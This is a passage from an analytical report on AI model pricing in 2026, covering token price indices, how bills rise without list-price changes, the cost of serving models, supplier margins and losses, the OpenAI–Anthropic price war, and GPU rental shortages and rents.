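Ramp's figures don't all agree. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a peak of $1.15 in March and a price of $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41%. Axios gives the peak as $1.22 in late February. Neither article explains the difference. Ramp may have revised its data, or the two figures may come from different averaging periods, but these are guesses. Ramp's April average of $0.72 comes from a page that covers other suppliers besides OpenAI and Anthropic, which could explain why it is so far below the March peak.

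Tunguz's chart has a similar problem. It shows token use at about 85 times its January 2025 level and spending at 29 times. Spending divided by use should give the price relative to January 2025, and 29 divided by 85 is 0.34, not the 0.46 he reports, so the price may have fallen by closer to two-thirds than a half. The price falls in every version, but no single one of these dollar figures is a reliable benchmark for a startup's own effective price.

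Ramp also tracks the two suppliers separately. In early September, businesses paid OpenAI $0.48 per million tokens and Anthropic $0.90. Roytburg reports that Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. The combined average of $0.68 implies that OpenAI processed slightly more than half of the tokens.

Silicon Data's index more than doubled between December 2025 and late May 2026, so it shows the spring rise more clearly than Ramp's index, which peaked three months earlier. Silicon Data's dollar level was higher than Ramp's in both May and October, even though its index also covers cheap open-weight models. This is another reason to compare changes in the indexes rather than their levels.

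Vercel hosts web applications and runs a gateway that gives their developers access to many companies' models. Its index gives no dollar price. Because the gateway's traffic comes from software that calls models directly, Vercel's index may be the closest of the three to a startup's position when it builds on an API.

At the end of November, Phillips (2026) wrote in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices were still depressed but AI chip rents had risen. Cheaper tokens had not reduced total bills. Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but spent about the same as before, and their total AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new high. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, and the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200.

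### Price cuts and changes in what is bought

An index of effective prices can fall even if no supplier cuts its prices. Suppose a buyer splits its tokens evenly between a model that costs $10 per million and one that costs $1, for an effective price of $5.50. If the buyer shifts to using the expensive model for only 20% of its tokens, the effective price falls to $2.80. That 49% drop is about the size of the fall in Ramp's index.

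Total use can grow while the index falls. In *华尔街激辩“Token经济学”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the journalist Long Yue (龙玥) gives the example of a market that sends 100 units of work to a $10 model one month. The next month it sends the same amount to that model and another 100 units to a $1 model. Demand doubles, but the index drops from $10 to $5.50.

To separate the two effects, a buyer can reprice last quarter's tokens at this quarter's rates, keeping the old mix of models. Suppose that in the first example the expensive model's price also falls from $10 to $8. At the old even split, the supplier's cut alone would lower the effective price by 18%, to $4.50. At the new split the price is $2.40, or 56% lower than originally, and the rest of that drop comes from the buyer's decision to use the expensive model less. A competitor would get only the first 18%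 without doing anything.

The same method can't be used for the public indices because their publishers don't release the underlying token counts, but the timing of the indices' movements offers some clues. By June 11, seven weeks before OpenAI cut the price of Luna, Silicon Data's index had fallen on 11 of the previous 12 days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's price cuts can't explain that. Changes in the mix or price cuts elsewhere could. Long reports that DeepSeek had cut prices by 75% and Xiaomi had cut prices for its MiMo models by nearly 99%. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, saw signs of a move to cheaper models at the time.

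Ramp's index also began to fall months before the July cuts. Switching to open-weight models contributed little to that decline, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open or Chinese models. The growing number of cached tokens from agents, which Chris Clark of OpenRouter pointed out to Phillips, probably contributed more.

List-price cuts seem to explain most of the fall in the average price per token in late summer. Frontier models' share of tokens also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, according to Roytburg. Ramp's figures for April imply that premium models cost about 1.5 times as much per token as other models, after caching. If the same gap still applied in August, the shift away from frontier models would have lowered the average price by only about 3%. Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's effective price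 fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%. The 3% estimate is rough, because Ramp's "premium" category may not match Roytburg's "frontier" category and the gap probably widened when Luna's price fell.

October's price drop doesn't seem to have come from buyers switching to cheaper models either. Kharazian found that the share of spending on Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra rose slightly that month, from 67.7% to 69.5%, while the average price fell by a fifth. The suppliers had just cut prices sharply on two of those lines.

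A shift toward premium models can also push the average price up. In Ramp's data, these models went from 5.7% of businesses' token costs in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026. Some of the increase that buyers noticed in the spring came from their own upgrades to these models.

### How a bill rises while the list price stands still

A supplier can make its customers pay more without raising a published rate, by withdrawing an old model and leaving only a more expensive replacement. By June 2026 Anthropic had retired Claude Haiku 3.5, which cost $0.80 for input and $4 for output, everywhere except on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Customers who bought it from Anthropic and wanted to stay on Haiku had to move to Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, a 25% increase.

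The new tokenizer in Claude 4.7 and later models had a similar effect, and it offsets part of the later price cuts. Text that counts as 1 million tokens on Opus 4.6 counts as about 1.3 million on Opus 5.5. Sending that text for the first time costs about $5.20 on Opus 5.5, at $4 per million tokens, compared with $5 on Opus 4.6, even though the list rate is 20% lower. Reading it from the cache costs about $0.26, at $0.20 per million, down from $0.50. The new input rates therefore save startups a lot on long agent sessions, which reuse cached text, but nothing on documents they send only once.

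Longer reasoning raises the bill because it uses more output tokens. CloudZero describes a developer who moved an application to one of Google's Gemini models that reasons before it answers. The daily bill rose from a few thousand Korean won to between 150,000 and 200,000 won ($100 to $140), even though the developer was using the service less. This is a single account from an online forum, and CloudZero has an interest in the problem because it sells software for tracking cloud costs, but the account fits the measurements by Chen and colleagues.

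Suppliers choose when promotional rates end. Through November 30, 2026, Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at half price by returning 50% of the customer's net spending as credits, while the list price stayed at $4 and $20. From December 1 the price doubles, which raises the cost of the 60-call job from $1.04 to $2.07. Google has also scheduled the rates for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to double on January 1, 2027, from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50. OpenAI promised its discount on GPT-5.6 Sol only until at least November 21. A return to the June rates would raise the cost of the 60-call job on that model by 30%, but would not affect customers who had already moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

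Suppliers can also start charging for things that used to be free. On July 1, 2026, Google began charging 10% more for its newer Gemini models when customers want the work done in a particular region. On November 13 it began billing for some long Gemini 4 answers that are cut off when the connection times out. From January 12, 2027, it will charge 1.25 times the input rate to write text to the cache on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Agents write nearly all of their fresh input to the cache, so for them this amounts to a 25% rise in the input rate.

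A subscription's usage limit is effectively part of its price. For several months, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its coding agent, twice the normal limits, and it ended the offer at the start of April 2026. A subscriber who had been using the whole allowance then got half as much work for the same monthly fee. That month OpenAI also announced that Codex would count usage by the token instead of by the message. Under the old system, a request to rewrite a large program used no more of the allowance than a short question.

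Also in April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using flat-fee Claude plans to run OpenClaw, a popular agent tool made by another developer. To keep using Claude with it, they had to pay by the token through the API. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, explained that demand was growing and that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Tangermann (2026) writes in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that the change cut off millions of users.

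Anthropic did not change its list prices that day, but some customers who had paid nothing extra began paying for every token. If a user's OpenClaw agent did one 60-call job each working day on Opus 4.7, the new charges came to about $82 a month (22 days × $3.74), on top of any subscription the user kept. Startups are most at risk early on, when founders may test a product on their own subscriptions and mistake the flat fee for the cost of running it.

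## What it costs to serve a model, and why prices sit above or below that cost

Running a trained model, which the industry calls inference, costs money mainly because it occupies expensive chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A supplier that rents its chips pays by the hour whether they are busy or idle. The cost per token therefore depends on the hourly rent, the number of tokens a chip handles each second and the share of the time it is busy.

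### The serving-cost formula

Cost per million tokens = GPU rent per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use)

Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour, handles 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time. It processes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.11. If the rent rises to $9, the cost rises to $2.50. To get back to $1.11, the supplier needs 4,500 tokens a second from the same chip, 2.25 times the original speed. Filling the idle time would not be enough, because even a chip that was always busy would cost $1.25 per million tokens at the higher rent.

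These figures are illustrative. A large model runs across many chips, so "tokens per second per chip" means the group's output divided by the number of chips. For a company that owns its chips, the rent represents the purchase price spread over their working life, plus power and upkeep. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data center takes $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even spread over ten years, the up-front cost is more than four times the operating cost, so an owner saves little by leaving chips idle.

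The Chinese developer DeepSeek published operating figures for one day in early 2025, when it processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072, or $0.11 per million tokens overall. Each server handled 73,700 tokens a second when reading input and 14,800 when writing output, or about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens at the same rent.

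Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and OpenAI charges six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) attributes this gap to physics rather than a choice about margins. DeepSeek's numbers only partly support this. Its cache supplied 56% of the input, which took very little computation per token. If those cache reads had cost nothing, fresh input would have cost about $0.14 per million tokens, and output only a little over twice as much. These figures cover one model on one day, but they suggest that suppliers have some freedom in how they divide their charges between input and output.

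### How efficiency gains enter the formula

Most ways of making a model cheaper to serve raise the number of tokens a chip handles each second. The most basic is batching, or processing many users' requests together. A chip rented at $4 an hour that serves one person at 100 tokens a second costs $11.11 per million tokens, even if it runs constantly. If it serves 40 people at 50 tokens a second each, it produces 2,000 a second and the cost drops to $0.56, but each person waits twice as long. This trade-off probably explains much of the surcharge for fast modes. Suppliers can also run work that can wait during hours when chips would otherwise sit idle, so they can afford to sell it at half price.

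Newer chips process more tokens per hour but also rent for more. If the rent rises by half and the number of tokens per hour triples, the cost per token halves. Raw arithmetic speed doesn't predict the gain well, because long agent sessions also need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

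Mixture-of-experts models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory, so the design is most economical for a supplier with enough traffic to keep many chips busy.

Storing a model's parameters at lower precision reduces the memory it needs. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with most of its parameters stored in about four bits each instead of the usual 16. At 16 bits its 117 billion parameters would fill about 234 gigabytes and need three 80-gigabyte chips. The model fits on one chip in the smaller format. Rounding numbers too coarsely makes a model less accurate, so OpenAI did the last stage of training with the rounding in place to limit this loss.

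In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its version made generation 1.8 times as fast, because the large model accepted 80–90% of the drafted tokens. The gain shrinks when a chip is already running a full batch, because checking wrong guesses uses capacity that other requests could have used.

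Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which has the same structure as V3, into a model with 14 billion parameters. The small model scored 69.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5%. A startup whose task resembles the competition problems loses less accuracy by using the small model than one whose task needs a broad knowledge of science.

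Stored context also lets a supplier with a high cache hit rate get more tokens out of each chip. Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens but not the cost per token. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Opus cost two-thirds more per output token, but its output for the same work cost 60% less.

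Gains from separate methods multiply, although they overlap in practice. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, including most of these methods, cut the cost of reaching a given score a little over 3-fold a year. At that pace, software would offset a rise in rent from $4 to $9 in about nine months.

### Why the price differs from the cost

A supplier that also develops models uses its chips for training and research as well as for customers. In a rough estimate, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic keeps its chips busy 60% of the time and sells half of that capacity to customers. At 60% use, the $4 chip from the example has a serving cost of $0.93 per million tokens. If only half of that use is for customers, the chip's rent comes to $1.85 per million tokens sold. A price of $1.50 would then cover the cost of serving customers but not the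 cost of all the company's chip use, so people could reasonably call it either profitable or subsidized.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing power to serve customers and $4.1 billion on training. By these estimates, revenue covered the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic would have needed prices about 50% higher, at the same volume of sales, to cover training as well.

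Skipping one training run would not save a developer much. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* includes an estimate that final runs used about 12% of research computing at the Chinese developer MiniMax, with a range of 6% to 24%. That estimate leaves out the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo models. Most of the other research computing goes on experiments and other development work. Customers of the finished model have to pay for that too, unless investors do.

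Prices can also fall toward the cost of serving, or below it. A company may accept a thin margin to win customers, or it may pay less for chips than its rivals do. Google serves its models on chips it designed, and Microsoft reportedly sells computing power to OpenAI below the market rate. A supplier with cheaper chips can make money at a price that would be a loss for someone renting at $4 an hour.

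Fixed contracts also push prices down when demand is weak. Anthropic's first public filing for its stock listing covered seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Once a supplier has paid for a chip, serving one more request on it costs little more than electricity, so the supplier is better off selling idle capacity cheaply than leaving it unsold. This doesn't explain Anthropic's price cuts in September 2026 very well, because the company was buying extra capacity at high prices that quarter. Competition and the lower computing needs of its new model are more likely reasons.

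Stock listings could push model prices up or down. New shareholders want profits, and May Habib, chief executive of the AI software company Writer, told Axios that model companies will raise prices after going public "because they have to." But investors also value growth, which price cuts can increase. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable, yet both cut prices in the weeks before Anthropic's filing became public.

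### What the suppliers earn and lose

Published margins are hard to compare because they leave out different costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating margin also subtracts research, training and staff costs, and both companies publish "adjusted" versions that leave some of those costs out.

| Company and period | Figure | What it leaves out |
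|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Gross margin of about 40% | Training, research and most staff |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Revenue 2.08 times computing costs | Staff and other costs |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Revenue 1.72 times computing costs | Staff and other costs |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating margin of 15% | Stock pay and charges for matching donations |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Operating loss of $567 million | Mostly non-cash financing charges |
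| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | Adjusted operating margin of −150% | Stock pay |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating margin of −109% | $2.6 billion of stock pay |

Anthropic's revenue and computing costs are the most informative figures on how prices compare with the cost of serving a model. In the third quarter the company took in $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the filing. That left $7.1 billion, or 42% of revenue. Sacra cautions that this 42% is not a gross margin, because the computing total covers more than serving customers. Since the total also includes training, revenue must have exceeded the cost of serving alone by more than $7.1 billion.

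Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which may be too low. The filing shows that revenue less all computing costs was 52% of revenue that quarter. The gross margin could be as low as 44% only if Anthropic had large direct costs besides computing, such as payments to the cloud platforms that resell its models.

Anthropic earned about $0.70 for each dollar of computing costs in the last quarter of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. The list price of its Opus models didn't change in that time, so growing sales and cheaper serving probably contributed more to the improvement than price rises did.

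The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of cheap capacity. It bought $5.0 billion of computing power, about half of its total, under short-term contracts, and says in its amended filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also reports a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic expects its own dedicated data centers to replace the short-term capacity at a lower cost.

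Price cuts hurt the quarter's results less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or under 4% of third-quarter revenue. Most of the effect of Opus 5.5's lower rates will show up in later results, because Anthropic released the model only eight days before the quarter ended.

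OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), adds that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay and differs from the cash OpenAI used up. With stock pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

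None of this shows whether OpenAI loses money on an API request, because its overall loss combines the cost of serving paying customers with the costs of training, research and a free service used by a large share of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. The percentages also make the gap with Anthropic look wider than it is, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If OpenAI counted the full value, its revenue and costs would rise by the same amount, and its loss would be a smaller percentage of revenue.

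### The price war of 2026

When the price cuts began in July 2026, customers could already switch models with little effort. Woolf adds that the leading models have become hard to tell apart except by feel. Startups also switch for reasons other than price. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

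Open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge, because customers have no reason to pay a closed supplier much more than the cost of running an open model that can do the same job. OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is an example. Woolf points to a chart OpenAI published with the cut, which plots models' quality against their cost per task. At the old price, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on that comparison.

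The limit is much tighter for small models than for large ones. Before the cut, the 60-call job described earlier cost about 19 times as much on Luna as on DeepSeek's small V4 Flash. It now costs less than twice as much on GPT-6 Luna. It still costs about 50 times as much on Opus 5.5, because many buyers don't see V4 Flash as a substitute for Opus.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, a performance gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A supplier can therefore charge a premium for a new ability for some months before an open model offers something similar.

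Few businesses have switched to open models so far, but the threat that they will can hold prices down. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a critic of AI spending who called some open models as good "without the price tag." Some practical objections to switching are also weakening. Sacra reports that Fireworks, an American hosting company, runs the Chinese model Kimi K3 only on US servers and keeps no customer data. The coding company Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model, which gives it more control over what it pays per request.

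Woolf also interprets the sequence of cuts as OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other. The clearest example is OpenAI's cut to the price of cache reads on GPT-6.1 Sol, to 5% of the input rate, a week after Anthropic set the same percentage on Opus 5.5. The launches on September 22 are weaker evidence because the two announcements were a few hours apart, which is enough time to change a price but not to develop a model.

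Lower prices brought in business. In the week ending August 18, Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth on OpenRouter by tokens processed, although a cheap model can process many tokens without earning much. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that price cuts, new models and a push into agents helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% that quarter, so OpenAI's gains did not come mainly from taking Anthropic's existing sales.

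### Are current prices a subsidy?

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, published in early 2026, compares AI companies to Uber and Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices and later charged more. It describes a lab as effectively losing money on every complex query. PitchBook's note on Anthropic also says the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving, and that private lenders cover the difference.

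The Axios article's claim conflicts with its own report that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025. A company that lost money on most of its requests could not keep 40% of its revenue after serving them. The claim fits 2024 better, and it may still be true of heavy users on flat subscriptions, which the article lists among the most subsidized products. By early 2026, many of those users were using their subscriptions for work. In February, 28% of what companies spent on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans.

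A startup that buys Claude by the token through the API is more likely to be helping to pay for Anthropic's subscribers and research than to be receiving a subsidy. Anthropic's accounts show that usage-based billing brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that revenue exceeded all computing costs in every quarter. If subscriptions lost money, usage-based customers must have paid even further above cost. Some individual models could still sell at a loss, since Anthropic doesn't publish margins by model.

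Independent hosts' prices are another guide to serving cost, because these companies don't have to recover the cost of training the open-weight models they run. OpenAI described its open-weight gpt-oss-120b as close to its o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks. In August 2025, the hosts Fireworks and Together AI both charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini. If the hosts were covering their costs, a supplier could serve a model of roughly that ability for about a seventh of OpenAI's price.

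That comparison has two weaknesses. First, o4-mini may be the larger model and so have cost more to run. Second, the hosts' prices may not reflect their costs, because hosts have venture investors and can sell below cost for a while to win customers, and two hosts with identical prices may have matched each other. DeepSeek's one-day figures avoid the second problem because they start from costs. At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, about 6.5 times the cost of the chips. DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual revenue was much lower, because it gave its chat service away, charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out the costs of research and staff.

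The evidence suggests that serving is profitable at ordinary API prices and that training and free users account for most of the losses. The evidence is good for Anthropic, suggestive for open-weight models and missing for OpenAI, which has not published an inference margin. Startups are still exposed to OpenAI's losses. To break even on its adjusted figures through higher prices alone, OpenAI would have to charge about 2.1 times as much, assuming sales and costs stayed the same, and many customers would leave long before that. It could also spend less on research or restrict free use.

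A company that hosts open-weight models has fewer choices, because it has no large research budget to cut and its price has to follow what it pays to rent chips. If the host in the first example charged $1.50 per million tokens, it would earn $0.39 on each million when chips cost $4 an hour. At $9 an hour it would lose $1.00 on each million, and it would have to raise its price, find a faster way to run the model or stop selling it. Open-weight models therefore protect startups from the leading suppliers' price rises only while hosts can rent chips cheaply.

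## How a shortage of computing power reaches an API customer

In April 2026, renters paid about $4.08 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest generation on the market. In late November they paid about $9.07 for the B200, one of the main Blackwell models. Yet the average price businesses paid per token fell by about half between its spring peak and October. A startup that buys tokens through an API doesn't pay for chips directly, so a shortage affects it later, often through a lower usage limit or an unavailable model instead of a higher price.

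### From the chip factory to the rented server

Nvidia designs most of the chips that cloud companies rent out, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that send data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory on one base, and server makers build the result into racks. The owner of the racks then needs a site with enough electricity, and usually a loan. Most owners are either hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialize in renting out AI chips. A delay at any step holds up the rest, because the owner can't rent out a processor without memory or a rack without power.

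Memory was the component in shortest supply at the start of the year. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), published in the spring by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts first-quarter contract prices for two common kinds of server memory at about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by far more than the extra cost of the parts. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the rent they expected no longer justified the purchase.

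By March the shortage had moved to finished servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, half the providers it asked had none left. A customer ordering a new Blackwell cluster had to wait until June or July, and buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Prices for gas turbines and data center space were also rising, a sign of pressure on power and sites.

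High-bandwidth memory also became more expensive in the summer. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a 20% rise in the contract price of HBM3e, the type used in Blackwell chips, and a forecast that the price of its successor, HBM4, will double in 2027. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027.

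By October the strain was greatest in financing. CoreWeave pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt because its existing customers have top credit ratings. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund its next data centers, now want 15% to 16%. Phillips expects AI to become more expensive to provide as borrowing costs rise and regulators push back against data center construction, an issue in November's elections.

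### Rents from the spring to the autumn peak

Rents had been falling for two years before the shortage. In SemiAnalysis' survey, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and around $1.70 in October 2025. The one-year rent then rose almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper as the far more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before.

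Blackwell rents rose faster, by 48% in the two months to April, from $2.75 an hour to $4.08. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20%. On Amazon's cloud, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for B200 chips on spot terms, which let the provider take the chips back at short notice. Spot rents for the B200 were flat in early August, but only briefly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%.

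Ornn, a company that builds price indices from completed rentals, recorded the highs. The table uses Ornn's November 24 readings and the falls from the peak, as reposted from a Chinese news agency by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%*. Together, these figures give the approximate peak.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak rent per hour | November 24 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | November 8 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
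| H200 | November 11 | about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | Mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

The H200, from the generation before Blackwell, has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. In late November it rented for more than twice the H100's price of $2.95. Part of that gap probably reflects the memory shortage, because a chip's memory limits how many long conversations it can serve at once.

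### The first falls, in November

On November 24 SemiAnalysis told its clients it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Its first example was SpaceX, which rents out part of its large AI data centers. SpaceX had cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering those chips to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

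SemiAnalysis did not publish the note, and 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026) reported on November 27 that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed it. The next day Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that small clusters were getting cheaper, which supports the account of the price cut.

Anthropic and Musk disagree about the future of the SpaceX lease. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement would not run past the middle of 2027, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the initial terms of some of the contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

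At $5 an hour, the lease of 50,000 H200 chips brings in about $183 million a month, which is small next to the $3.1 billion a month Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract. Google pays $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029. Anthropic could give up the H200s simply because it is receiving newer chips.

Other reports are consistent with the SpaceX cut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that built up within weeks. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggest that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use and were quietly trying to sublet them.

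Contract rents for the B300 and GB300, the newest Blackwell models, fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis. For most contract lengths this was the first monthly fall on record, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply and sees no weakening of demand. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for rentals of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short rentals. New US export rules have also freed up about 300 megawatts that overseas customers used to rent.

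SemiAnalysis estimates elsewhere that 50 megawatts run about 24,000 GB300 chips. At that ratio, the 600 megawatts would run roughly 290,000 chips and the 300 megawatts about 145,000. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and bargain over the price, which was hardly possible earlier in the year. JPMorgan estimated in June that suppliers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

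The fall in GPU rental prices is recent and uneven. In the week to November 28, the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88 and the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even after the autumn falls, a B200 cost more than twice as much to rent as Blackwell chips had in April.

### Why the indices disagree

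Advertised rental prices for a chip can be more than a quarter higher than the prices of completed rentals in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. A newcomer without a contract would pay the advertised rate. Most chips are rented through private contracts of six months or longer, at undisclosed prices.

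Advertised rates are also slow to change. Providers usually hold their on-demand price, the rate for renting by the hour without a commitment, steady for months while the share of chips in use rises and falls. SemiAnalysis therefore considers that share a better guide than price to demand for these rentals. According to its data, on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April, and one-year contract prices rose 38% between October and March. Over the same October-to-March period, the broader index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives hyperscalers' prices extra weight, went from $2.84 to $2.80, so it did not reflect the shortage.

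The choice of chips matters as much. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median on-demand rate for its newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November. The November rate is little more than half of Ornn's B200 peak that month, partly because the group includes a gaming card, the RTX 5090. The median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 over the same period, so a startup whose supplier can use old hardware may have faced no shortage.

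Longer contracts normally cost less per hour, but this can reverse when buyers fear a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure chips for later. An index of long contracts can then be higher than an index of hourly rentals, even for the same chips and providers.

Rents also vary with cluster size. Musk responded to reports of a cooldown by saying that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising, sometimes steeply, for large clusters with the fast internal connections that training needs. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that SpaceX's average rent per chip is rising. He gave no figures, and he has computing capacity to sell, including about 10 gigawatts planned for 2027. The average could also rise because a larger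 share of the chips goes into expensive clusters, even if no customer's rent changes.

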